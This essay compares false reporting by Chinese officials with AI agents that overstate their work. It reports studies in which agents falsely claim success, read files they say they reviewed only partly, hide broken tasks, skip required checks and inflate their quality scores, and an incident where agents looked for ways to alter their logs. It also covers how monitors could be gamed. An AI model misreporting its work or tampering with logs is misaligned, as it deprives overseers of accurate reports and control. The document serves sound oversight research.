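Neither test can prove that a particular official lied. In the invented example, 24 cities just met their target, and 15 of them would probably have done so anyway. Some of the other nine may have met it by pushing their factories rather than by lying. A superior who punished all 24 would punish more innocent leaders than guilty ones.

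Repeated results are stronger evidence of false reporting than a single result. If a city reports an air index of 99 or 100 on 40 days in a year and 101 or 102 on only two, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But even that pattern would not show which readings were false or who changed them.

Comparing a reported figure with an independent one can identify a suspicious report from a single city in a single year. If a city reports 10% more industrial output while its value-added tax receipts fall, the discrepancy warrants a check, though it may have an innocent cause, such as a new tax exemption. Proof has to come from witnesses or from records such as a company's real sales ledger or the bank statements that showed Nanning refunding its own fees. These tests are most useful for deciding whose records to examine first.

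### Matching an agent's claims to its transcript

With AI agents, a checker can start from the records. In the payment code review, the security subagent opened seven files and reported no weaknesses in 12. To test that report, the checker breaks it into specific claims, such as "the agent read all 12 files", and works out what the transcript would contain if each claim were true. If the agent read all 12 files, their text should appear in the results of its tool calls. A list of file names would not be enough, because an agent can list a folder without opening the files in it.

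The checker has to search the subagents' transcripts as well as the orchestrator's. Otherwise, an honest orchestrator that had delegated all the reading would seem to have falsely claimed that the reading was done. Smyth and colleagues, who built OverclaimBench this way, first had to gather the subagents' records because each company's coding tool stores them differently.

Software can do most of the matching. Smyth and colleagues used a program to find the files the agent hadn't read, then gave the language model only that list and the agent's report. The model had to decide whether the agent claimed to have read those files, admitted the gap or didn't mention it, which is a much narrower question than whether the agent did a good job.

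Checking a report against the list of files an agent opened can still overstate what the agent read. An agent may open a file, read the first ten lines and never reach a mistake on line 20. Smyth and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the agent had seen every line it needed to notice the mistakes they had planted.

### Checking what the agent changed

A checker can examine the results of many tasks without reading the transcript. If an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund of $686 is on its way, the airline's database should contain the refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines false success as an agent claiming to have completed a task when the final state of the system shows otherwise.

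Advani analysed 9,876 runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Software compared the final state of each system with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. Advani then searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claimed success or admitted failure. People agreed with this sorting 91.5% of the time on a sample of 200.

| Kind of task | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
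|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

Agents falsely claimed success in 616 runs, about 6% of the total. False claims were rare in the telecom tasks, possibly because the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one kind of task, and telecom differs from airlines and shops in other ways too.

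False success was more common in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents handle tasks such as email, payments and shopping. Some agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. They recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. This figure does not describe agents in general, because the models were much older than today's and Advani left out agents that always recorded success and runs that stopped without an entry.

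Smyth and colleagues also cite a study by Guo and colleagues that made tasks impossible by breaking tools or removing files. Agents concealed the problem and reported success. A final-state check catches this well, because reporting that a refund was made doesn't add it to the database.

Asking another language model to read the whole run was a poor way to detect false successes. Advani scored detection on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from real ones. No model judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, even when given the full list of requirements. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. A simple program that learned which words and phrases went with false success scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

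The judges were also older models, so newer ones may do better. The simple program detects the wording agents use when they fail. If developers used it to decide rewards in training, agents could learn to avoid that wording without doing more of the work.

An agent can also reach the correct final state by breaking the rules. Advani cites a study of similar customer-service tasks in which 27% to 78% of apparent successes involved a violation of procedure, such as skipping a required check. Only the transcript would show that an agent refunded the right customer without verifying their identity.

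### What developers object to

Benchmarks show what agents do on tasks that researchers chose. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary work, using 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. It looked for cases where an agent departed from what the developer asked for or wanted and the developer objected.

Of the 16,118 episodes found, about 3,600 involved inaccurate self-reporting, usually a premature claim that something worked or was finished. In nearly 6,200, agents violated an explicit instruction. The two often occurred together. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent wrongly claimed to have met a condition the developer had set.

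Most episodes wasted time or damaged trust but did no lasting harm to the software. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3% and after the developer objected in over 91%.

Episodes per developer message fell over time, while the share involving inaccurate self-reports rose. That share could rise even if false reports became rarer, as long as other problems declined faster. The rise was not statistically significant in either code editors or command-line tools alone. Inaccurate reports were more common in command-line sessions, which make up more of the later data, so the shift toward those sessions may explain part of the overall rise.

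A language model found the episodes, and a second check by the same model discarded 46% of them as unsupported. Some of the discarded episodes had been flagged for conduct that the developer had not minded. Others involved failures that were attributed to the agent but depended on files missing from the log. Human reviewers then judged 93% of a sample of 200 of the remaining episodes to be genuine. Anyone who uses a model to search transcripts for false reports should expect many false positives before a similar check.

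Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers noticed and complained about. The log contains no objection from developers who quietly fixed the code or believed the false report. The study therefore misses the most successful false reports, whereas OverclaimBench can find them because it checks every report against the files.

### Agents and pass marks

Developers could also check whether agents' results bunch just above a target. Suppose 100 subagents each have to write tests that run at least 80% of the changed lines in a program, and almost all of them finish between 80 and 82%. This would not be suspicious in itself, because an agent told to work until it reaches 80% should stop there.

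The test is much more useful when the task can be repeated. The developer can give another 100 subagents the same brief without the numerical target and see where they stop, whereas researchers have to estimate what Chinese cities would have reported without a target.

The developer can then measure the coverage again. If an agent reported 81% but its tests run only 76% of the lines, the reported figure was false. If the figure is correct, the developer can plant errors in the code and count how many the tests catch. If tests written by agents with a target reach 80% coverage but catch fewer errors than other agents' tests with the same coverage, the target has probably distorted the agents' work.

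### What the transcript leaves out

A transcript can prove that an individual report is false, which a bunching test cannot do. But the transcript has to be stored where the agent cannot access it, as the July 2026 incident showed.

Even an accurate transcript can be incomplete. It may show that an agent sent an email but not whether the email arrived, or that the agent started a program on another computer but not what the program did. Tang and colleagues found that logs people export may also leave out tool results.

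Vague claims are hard to check even against a complete record. The record can show whether an agent "opened all 12 files", but no single action in it would show that the agent "reviewed the code carefully". An orchestrator can avoid much of this problem by asking each subagent to list the files it opened, the tests it ran and anything it left undone.

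## Measuring results without relying on those being graded

A principal can measure results using a source that the worker does not control. An orchestrator that asks each subagent which files it opened is relying on the subagent's own report. China has tried using such independent sources for GDP and, more thoroughly, for air pollution, where researchers can compare official measurements with satellite data.

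| Who produces the figure | Example | What a local official can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The official's own office | Qing county's online sales | Invent the figure |
| A central office, using local data | Provincial GDP from 2019 | Falsify the data before the central office gets them |
| An automatic sensor that the city runs | City air monitors in 2015 | Block the sensor, or clean the air only around it |
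| A sensor that an outside company runs | City air monitors from late 2016 | Do the same, or win over the company |
| Citizens | Complaints about a factory | Discourage people from complaining |

The table lists sources from least to most independent. Citizens come last because most gain nothing from an official's good score. However, they can report only what they notice.

### Taking GDP away from the provinces

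Provincial statistics offices, which answered to provincial leaders, used to calculate their own provinces' GDP. In 2017 the central leadership approved a plan to end this, and the national statistics bureau took over, starting with the 2019 figures. Provincial offices now likewise calculate GDP for their cities.

The provinces' figures used to add up to more than the national total, but now they roughly match it. That doesn't prove the new figures are right, because the same bureau produces both the provincial and the national figures. The bureau also still depends on what firms report, so its totals can be wrong even if it adds everything up correctly. In 2026, years after the takeover, Qing county's officials got online retailers to overstate their sales.

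### The day monitoring became automatic

Air pollution is easier to measure without local help. Under a 2013 plan, cities installed monitors that send hourly readings of six pollutants to the central government, which publishes them online. In many large cities, the monitors replaced manual stations whose results were reported by local officials.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared pollution readings at 654 stations in 123 Chinese cities before and after the day each city switched to automated monitoring. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

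They used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump on a known date. When a city changed its equipment, it changed how it measured and reported pollution. Factories, traffic and heating were unlikely to produce much more pollution that day, so real pollution should have been about the same just before and just after. Weather can also change overnight, so the researchers had to allow for it.

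Satellites offer a separate check because they measure how much light airborne particles block, and no local official can alter their readings. Comparing them with the stations helps to distinguish several explanations:

| What happens | Station readings | Satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution rises across the city | Rise | Rise |
| Officials stop falsifying | Rise | Stay the same |
| Officials start falsifying | Fall | Stay the same |
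| Officials clean up only near stations | Fall | Fall near stations, change little elsewhere |

Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the 35% result and found that it held up when they controlled for weather in different ways. Satellite readings did not jump in the full sample when monitoring became automatic. They did jump in one subsample with alternative weather data, but by too little to matter. The 35% rise therefore came from the change in measurement rather than a change in air quality.

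It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from ending falsification and how much from better equipment. If the old equipment had simply missed some particles, readings should have risen almost everywhere. They rose in just over 70% of cities, and the rise was statistically significant in 33 of those, according to *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association. An earlier version of *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in more polluted ones. That fits falsification, though poorer cities may also have had worse equipment.

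If falsification explains most of the jump, officials must have lowered readings on heavily polluted days as well as around the blue-sky cut-off, where Ghanem and colleagues detected manipulation. Changing a few readings from 103 to 99 could not have lowered the average this much.

The false readings probably also affected people's health. After monitoring became automatic, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and searches for air filters by 28%. Greenstone and colleagues concluded that people had been spending too little on protection because they did not know how bad the air was.

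### More penalties, mostly nearby

Accurate air-quality readings reduce pollution only if someone acts on them. In *Informed Enforcement* (2020, published in 2024), Axbard and Deng studied 177 smaller cities that got their first monitors in 2015. They matched more than 55,000 records of environmental penalties with the locations of about 36,000 manufacturing firms, then compared firms near a monitor with firms further away in the same city.

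For firms within 10 kilometres of a monitor, the chance of a penalty for air pollution in a given year rose by 0.78 percentage points more than for firms further away. The average chance was 1.3%, so this was an increase of about 60%. Beyond 15 kilometres, the monitors had no detectable effect. Penalties for water pollution and solid waste did not change, so cities had not become stricter in general with firms near a monitor.

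Officials also seem to have acted on what the monitors recorded. Rain clears particles from the air, and the monitors' effect on penalties was about half as large in wetter years as in drier ones. Rainfall made no difference to penalties where there was no monitor. The worst polluters near a monitor were more likely to receive a fine, a suspension and an order to upgrade their equipment in the same year.

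Stricter enforcement near monitors might only have moved pollution elsewhere, so Axbard and Deng also used satellite data to measure pollution across whole cities. Central rules set the number of monitors by a city's population and built-up area, so Axbard and Deng could compare cities just above and just below a threshold for an additional monitor. Each additional monitor increased enforcement by about 20% and reduced citywide pollution by about 3%. Monitors seemed to work only where the mayor was young enough to win promotion, which suggests that they worked by strengthening an existing incentive.

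Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets*, a summary of their 2024 journal article. After monitoring became automatic, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor fell by 3.2% relative to unmonitored areas, but the effect on whole cities was small and statistically insignificant. They found 121 policy documents from 72 cities that ordered special measures near monitors, such as limits on traffic or coal. Satellites also recorded less industrial heat and more humidity around the monitors, which is consistent with cities closing plants and spraying water there.

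The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation. When falsifying readings became harder, officials there seem to have concentrated their efforts on the monitored areas instead, much as others did upstream of water monitors.

These two studies disagree less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues included large cities that already had stations, while Axbard and Deng studied cities with no earlier monitoring and estimated the effect of adding one more monitor. Each extra monitor makes it harder to clean only the air being measured. Still, the 3% reduction depends on comparing cities with different numbers of monitors, so it does not show that installing a single monitor would clean up a whole city.

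### Cotton in the sampler

An accurate sensor can give a false reading if someone tampers with it. In February and March 2016, officials in Chang'an, a district of Xi'an, stuffed cotton into the air intakes of an automatic monitor. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports 28 acts of tampering by four employees. The head of the monitoring unit told the court that the district's environmental chief had ordered them "to do whatever it takes" to lower the readings.

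An outside company already maintained the station, and local officials had no right to enter it. But when the station moved to a university roof, the head of the monitoring unit got hold of a key and memorised the password, according to a summary of the judgment on InforMEA, a website for environmental law. His subordinates later deleted the surveillance footage.

The national monitoring centre noticed the unusually low readings during an audit on 5 March. That evening, the station's PM10 reading fell from 361 to 213 in three hours, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next day, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour, while readings at nearby stations barely changed. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) cites press reports that officials sometimes took the cotton out when readings fell too low and put it back when pollution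 rose. The court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison.

In Linfen, a city in Shanxi, tampering went on for longer. People interfered with six stations more than 100 times in the year from April 2017. By then, private companies under contract to the environment ministry were supposed to run all such stations. According to China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data*, the former head of the city's environmental bureau had asked an official for ways to "beautify" the data. Those who tampered with the stations were promised 3,000 yuan a month and given masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities. As in Xi'an, the national centre noticed abnormal readings, and courts sent five people to prison.

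Both cases came to light because the false readings looked odd beside other data. Someone who lowered every station's readings by 5% would be much harder to catch. Tampering also doesn't always require a key. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) describes a case in which officials used a water truck to improve a station's readings.

### Hiring the company that runs the monitors

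The ministry had tried to make it hard for cities to influence the private companies. It divided the country's stations into 12 groups, each spread over several provinces, and gave two groups to each of six companies. The ministry chose and paid the companies, so a city could not dismiss its operator for reporting bad air.

Axbard and Deng found that station readings matched satellite data more closely after private companies took over, and that each monitor had a larger effect on enforcement and pollution. They treat this result cautiously because the takeover happened everywhere at about the same time, so they had no similar, unchanged cities for comparison.

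But cities could still offer the companies other work, such as equipping monitoring stations in industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues examined contracts between city environmental bureaus and the six companies. After the takeover, the chance that a city gave a contract in a given quarter to the company running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a baseline of 12.5%. The increase came mainly from cities whose Party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

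After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings from its stations fell by 3.3% to 5%, depending on the measure, while satellite readings did not change significantly. Air-pollution penalties also became less common for firms within 15 kilometres of a station than for more distant ones. Fisman and colleagues interpret this as an unspoken exchange of contracts for favourable readings. It resembles collusion, except that a contractor helped the city, rather than a supervising level of government.

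The study contains no direct evidence of such a deal, and cities chose when to sign the contracts. Its satellite figure is an average over a 10-kilometre radius, so it might miss a clean-up limited to the streets beside a station. Falsification is still the better explanation, because the readings dropped soon after cities signed, and penalties for nearby polluters fell at the same time.

The apparent understatement is also much smaller than before automation, at 3.3 to 5% compared with a jump of 35% when the manual system ended. These figures come from different cities and years, so the comparison is only rough. Still, an outside operator with a conflict of interest may be much better than officials who report their own results.

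Outside companies can also help polluters directly. Sixth Tone reported that in Tangshan, employees of a private monitoring company destroyed monitoring equipment to help a steel maker produce false emissions data.

### What citizens can add

Public readings let residents compare the official figure with the air outside. Researchers disagree about how much attention people pay to them. Greenstone and colleagues found the large rise in searches for masks and filters, but Axbard and Deng found little sign that extra monitors made people in smaller cities more aware of pollution. A sudden rise in reported pollution may attract more attention than one more monitor in a city that already has two.

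Yang and colleagues found that cities focused their clean-up more narrowly around monitors in provinces where citizens were less involved in environmental issues. Residents who complain about a factory far from any monitor may make it harder for officials to neglect the area. But provinces with more and less public involvement also differ in wealth and education, so involvement may not explain the difference in clean-up.

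Beijing also has channels that bypass local governments. Xinhua's reporters write confidential reports for leaders, and citizens can petition higher offices by letter or in person. Their effect is harder to measure than a sensor's, because outsiders rarely know what a confidential report contained or what a leader would have done without it. These channels also work only if the leader wants the information, as the Great Leap famine showed.

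### When agents rate themselves

Before any work begins, AI agents can mislead a principal by overstating how good they are. This matters most when an orchestrator chooses among agents from different companies, some of which may want to attract more work. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a pool of ten agents with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45.

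The simulation assigned 100 tasks in each of three ways. When it chose agents at random, the average quality of the work was 0.68. When it always chose the agent with the highest self-declared score, quality fell to 0.55, because an agent with a true quality of 0.55 could claim 0.97 and get every task ahead of an honest agent at 0.95. When it used attested scores, which someone other than the agent had verified, quality was 0.95.

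That last result was guaranteed, because Prakash set the attested scores equal to the agents' true quality. Real tests would contain errors and could become outdated whenever a company changed its model. A coding score may also be a poor measure of writing ability.

Choosing agents by their self-declared scores did worse than choosing at random in only ten of the 36 versions of the simulation, mainly when at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and exaggerated a lot. Choosing the highest claim does worse than chance only if the agent making that claim is worse than the average agent. If one agent exaggerates mildly, self-declared scores can still be useful.

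Prakash also ran a small test with real models. One version of Claude Haiku had instructions to answer in one or two sentences but claimed a quality of 0.95, more than either the standard Haiku or the stronger Claude Sonnet claimed. The test used ten reasoning tasks, which Sonnet graded out of 10. Always choosing the model with the highest claim scored 8.90, while choosing by attested quality scored 9.30, the same as choosing at random. Ten tasks are too few to establish a difference this small, and Sonnet graded some of its own answers.

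Both tests show why an orchestrator should not treat a self-declared score as a measurement, though not how often agents exaggerate, because Prakash decided in advance which ones would. Instead of relying on these scores, an orchestrator could keep its own record of each agent's performance. Prakash lists such records as a separate type of evidence, alongside tests by outside bodies.

### Tests and logs the agent cannot change

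The same distinction applies once the work has started. In the payment code review, the developer could get most of the important facts from either of two sources:

| What the developer wants to know | Source the subagent can change | Source kept out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Which files it opened | Its final report | A transcript stored outside its workspace |
| Whether its tests find errors | The results it reports | Errors planted in a separate copy of the code |
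| How many tokens it used | Its own count | The model provider's bill |

A test held by the principal works best if the agent can't read or edit it. An agent that can read the test may write code that passes it but fails on everything else. The principal should therefore run the test outside the agent's environment, on a copy of the finished work. The principal should also limit how often the agent learns its score, because an agent that gets a new score after each of 50 attempts can work out much of the test by trial and error.

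Logs need similar protection, because agents in the July 2026 incident looked for ways to alter theirs. The software that runs an agent should record each action as it happens and send the record to storage where the agent cannot change or delete entries.

The Xi'an station had a lock, a password and a camera, but local officials obtained the key and the password and erased the footage. A developer should check which passwords and permissions an agent could obtain while working, including those it isn't supposed to use. Comparing subagents' results can catch some of what these precautions miss. If one subagent scores far higher than 20 others with the same brief, its transcript is a good place to start.

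A hidden test also covers only part of the work, just as an air-quality monitor measures only the air around it. If agents can guess that a test will look for stolen card data, they may check for that carefully and neglect double charges. Choosing at random which parts of the code to test makes it harder for them to guess.

### How much of the automation result carries over?

Greenstone and colleagues found that reported performance got 35% worse as soon as officials stopped producing the figures themselves. Reported performance should also get worse when AI agents that overstate their work stop reporting their own results, but the size of the change could be very different.

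The agents' motives are less certain than the officials' were, but that matters little for this finding because a hidden test corrects honest mistakes as well as false claims. Beijing had a similar information gap to an orchestrator's, since it too relied on reports from whoever did the work.

Like a sensor, a program that counts planted errors has no stake in the result. A language model that reads the code and gives an opinion is less independent, especially if it is a copy of the subagent. Subagents cannot offer contracts to their checkers as the cities did, but a company selling an agent could offer business to whoever vouches for its quality. That risk is an inference from the Chinese case.

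Repeating the work is much easier with agents than with cities. Each Chinese city switched to automatic monitoring once, so researchers had to compare the days before and after. A developer could give the same task to 200 subagents and tell half of them that their own reports would determine their score and the other half that a hidden test would. Comparing each agent's report with its test result would show how much the agent overstated its work. To find out whether the hidden test also changed the work itself, the developer would need another measure that neither group knew about, like the satellite data in China.

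## Inspecting and auditing the work

A sensor or a hidden test can check one result automatically, but someone usually has to examine the work itself to find out whether a factory runs its filters at night or whether a subagent read the code. Inspectors never have time to examine everything, so principals check part of the work and rely on the risk of a check to deter cheating on the rest.

### How much to check

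Suppose a false report gains an official *g* points and exposure costs *F* points. If the chance of exposure is *p*, lying doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

For example, if a false investment figure adds 10 points to a county's score and the county loses 50 points when the city exposes it, the city has to expose more than 20% of false reports to deter them. If its auditors recognise a false figure 80% of the time, it has to audit just over 25% of all reports.

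The city has to audit many more reports if counties can win over its auditors. If a share *s* of auditors keep quiet about what they find, the city has to audit more than 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × (1 − *s*)) of the reports.

| Auditors who keep quiet | Reports the city has to audit |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 80% | 125%, which is impossible |

The province can discourage cover-ups by rechecking some of the audits. Suppose that when a recheck reveals a cover-up, the auditor loses 100 points and the county loses 50. If the province rechecks a share *q* of audits, the auditor will want a favour worth at least 100*q* points to stay quiet. The county still risks exposure by the recheck, so it will offer at most 50(1 − *q*). They cannot agree on a favour once *q* is above one third. Since the city audits a quarter of the reports, the province has to recheck only about 8% of all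 reports.

A much larger penalty would reduce the total amount of checking but leave it all to a handful of people. If the county lost 500 points when a false report was exposed, the city would have to expose only one false report in 50. But the county would also offer an auditor ten times as much to stay silent, and the province would have to recheck over 83% of the audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, point out that rare rechecks are easier to corrupt, because there are fewer people to bribe and each recheck matters more. They favour moderate penalties and a moderate chance of a check.

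### Who pays the auditor

There is little randomised evidence from China on who should choose and pay auditors. Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors had probably not taken all the measurements. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true share was 59%.

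For 233 of the 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Other experts repeated 20% of these auditors' visits, usually within days. In the second year, pay rose with accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate.

The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

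| | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Assigned auditors still reported too many narrow passes, but far fewer than auditors under the old system. The plants they audited also became cleaner. Organic pollution in the waste water roughly halved, and average particulates fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, against a limit of 150. The researchers roughly estimated that proper audits and rechecks under the new system cost an extra $580 per plant per year. They changed assignment, payment and rechecking together, so it is impossible to tell from the experiment which change mattered most.

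Another part of the experiment tested whether more frequent government inspections would work on their own. Extra inspectors raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 visits a year. In preliminary results, regulators cited the plants with extra inspections more than twice as often, but they did not significantly increase closures or power cutoffs, and pollution did not fall significantly. The extra inspections raised *p* in the formula, but *F* stayed small.

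### A month of inspectors

China's central government has preferred short, intense campaigns. Between December 2015 and late 2017, it sent inspection teams to all 31 provinces in five rounds, for about a month each. The teams made unannounced visits to firms and set up hotlines for complaints. They punished more than 29,000 companies and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

In *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu (2020) used weekly sulphur dioxide readings from the monitors nearest 973 coal power plants in 89 cities to compare cities under inspection with cities that were not. The central government sent inspectors to every province regardless of its record and kept the timing secret until shortly before each visit, so the inspected cities were not simply the dirtiest ones.

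Sulphur dioxide fell by slightly less than a quarter while the inspectors were there (25 to 27% on the paper's logarithmic scale). The improvement then faded and was gone 24 to 36 weeks after they left.

About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas but are expensive to run. Emissions of nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with the amount of power a plant generates, dropped by only 3 to 7%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from plants switching on their scrubbers. After the inspectors left, nitrogen oxide emissions rose above their earlier level for nearly six months, which suggests that plants had also postponed some production.

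Automatic monitors sent their readings to Beijing, so it could have seen the pollution return. Plants owned by the central or provincial government went back to their old pollution levels soonest. City officials have little power over companies that outrank them, so these plants may have been more confident of going unpunished. Karplus and Wu also suggest that firms expected the inspections to happen only once, since Beijing waited until the first full cycle had ended to announce that it would repeat them.

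Other studies disagree about the size and duration of the effect. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that some improvement lasted, mainly in sulphur dioxide and larger particles. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found reductions in particles and carbon monoxide but no significant change in sulphur dioxide. City air contains pollution from homes and traffic as well as factories, so readings near power plants better reflect what inspected firms did. But those readings cover one industry in six provinces, and other firms may have made more lasting changes.

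### When residents complain

Karplus and Wu report in a research brief that the hotlines did not make the improvement last. Complaints can be much more effective when they are public. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), a national experiment on 24,620 plants that produced more than 75% of China's industrial emissions. Automatic equipment on the plants sent hourly readings to regulators and the public, but more than a third of the plants had still broken emissions limits in 2019.

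Each day for eight months in 2020, the researchers listed the plants that had exceeded a limit the day before. They had randomly assigned each plant to a group, which determined whether volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the firm, complained publicly on the social media site Weibo, or did nothing. The volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations.

Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60%, while private complaints with almost the same wording reduced them by about 25%. Public complaints also cut sulphur dioxide concentrations in emissions by 12.2%. The researchers found no sign that firms had falsified their readings instead of reducing pollution.

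Regulators already had the readings, so none of these complaints gave them new information. The complaints instead affected whether anyone acted on a violation once it had been noticed. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints shifted regulators' attention from helping growth towards preventing unrest.

A complaint's popularity also affected how regulators responded. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?* explains that the researchers paid a social media company to add likes and shares to half of the public complaints. Adding ten likes and shares to posts that would otherwise have had fewer than one made regulators 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to visit the plant.

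A company could presumably buy the same attention for a false complaint about a competitor. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* notes that firms often submit biased complaints about their rivals and that inspectors find complaints costly to verify. In the experiment, the monitors had already confirmed every violation.

Regulators who spend more time on one plant might also neglect others. To test this, the researchers put 95% of monitored plants in some cities into the groups that could receive complaints, and 70% in the rest. Plants outside those groups did not pollute more in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in the air there was 3.5% lower, though only weakly significantly so. The experiment was too short to show whether regulators would keep responding once complaints became routine.

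### Four chances to notice finished pipes

In the Baotou case, a district won bond money by presenting finished gas pipes in housing estates as a new project, although the funding rules excluded finished work. According to Xinhua's notice, there was a failure at every stage.

| Stage | Who was responsible | Check they skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Application, May 2024 | Kundulun district | Turning down work it knew was finished |
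| Review of the application | District and city departments | Reading the papers closely enough to see obvious forgeries |
| Investment review | The reviewers | Visiting the site |
| Payment, September 2025 | The officials who released 22 million yuan | Examining the supervision records, which were also forged |

The district knew the truth and let the forgery go ahead, whereas the notice accuses the later reviewers only of carelessness. Between the last two stages, the project went out to public tender and officially entered construction. The people who released the money had a deadline for paying it out, so a target for spending quickly helped defeat the check on what the money was buying.

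Several reviews provide much less protection when they all depend on the same documents. If three reviewers each catch half of all forgeries and their mistakes are unrelated, one forgery in eight gets past all three. If they all miss the same forgeries, half get through, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Visiting one housing estate would have helped more than having another careful reviewer read the same documents in the office.

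### Which kind of inspection?

An announced inspection is a poor guide to what happens on other days. *Under the Spotlight* cites a 2021 study that found American polluters emitted significantly less on days when the government had scheduled air measurements. Announced inspections are still useful for collecting records or helping an office fix a known problem. China's central inspectors arrived at factories unannounced, but the factories knew which month they might come. Random inspections deter cheating all year only if the next one could come in any week.

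Checking a random sample is usually enough to deter cheating or to estimate how common it is. If five of 100 reports are false, a random sample of 20 has a 68% chance of including at least one. Finding one is a good reason to look further, but the sample will probably miss most of the false reports. A principal who cannot tolerate even one failure, such as a leak of a dangerous chemical, has to check everything.

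Choosing who inspects means trading knowledge against independence. Burns, on the IMF's blog, describes a system in which audit bureaus belong to the local governments whose targets they monitor, while specialist agencies are checked from one level up. A city's family-planning agency, for example, checks the county's. Inspectors that close know where to look, but Zhou's account of collusion explains why they may help to hide what they find. Inspectors from Beijing have less reason to protect a county, but they know less about it and soon leave. The Indian experiment suggests a sensible compromise, in which local experts do most of the audits, a third party assigns and pays them, and outsiders repeat a random sample of the audits.

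Paper reviews are cheap and can catch sums that don't add up or figures that contradict another agency's. They work badly when the applicant wrote all the papers. A principal with money for 100 paper reviews could do 80 and spend the remaining money on a few visits, chosen at random so that no applicant can count on avoiding one.

### Auditing agents

A deployed subagent isn't being scored, so an audit of its work mainly catches errors. During training, though, developers can use audits to make false reports score worse than honest ones. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report of a complete review, 0.6 to an honest report of a partial one, and 0 to a false claim of a complete review that an audit exposes. If audits expose a fraction *p* of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − *p* on average, which is worse than honesty only if *p* is above 40%. If an exposed claim scores −1 instead,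 that threshold falls to 20%.

Software can compare every report with the list of files in the transcript, so developers need to sample only for harder questions, such as how carefully the agent read the files. Smyth and colleagues report that agents read less than half of the text in 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs in which they opened every file. A person or another model has to read some transcripts in full to decide whether such skimming was reasonable, and choosing those transcripts at random prevents agents from getting credit for long reports that nobody examines.

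Repeating the task with a new subagent can also expose a false all-clear, unless both copies of the model overlook the same security hole.

Planted defects avoid this problem because the developer already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues describe a similar idea from the economist David Rahman of slipping an extra $20 into a cash register to see whether the cashier reports it. They thought it impractical for pollution because the regulator would have to encourage some factories to pollute more, but planting defects in a copy of the code does no such harm.

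A planted defect must be possible to find. Smyth and colleagues checked that a model given only the relevant files would report each planted defect and stop reporting it once they had fixed the file. In the full task, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it, and 1.8% when they had not. If misses were independent, an agent that had read the right lines would miss three defects out of three only about once in 200 attempts. But some defects are harder to find than others, so an agent that misses three may just have been given three hard ones.

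### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one language model to judge another's work, which creates a risk like the one in Baotou, where each reviewer missed what the last one had missed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap. They started from an existing formula,

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

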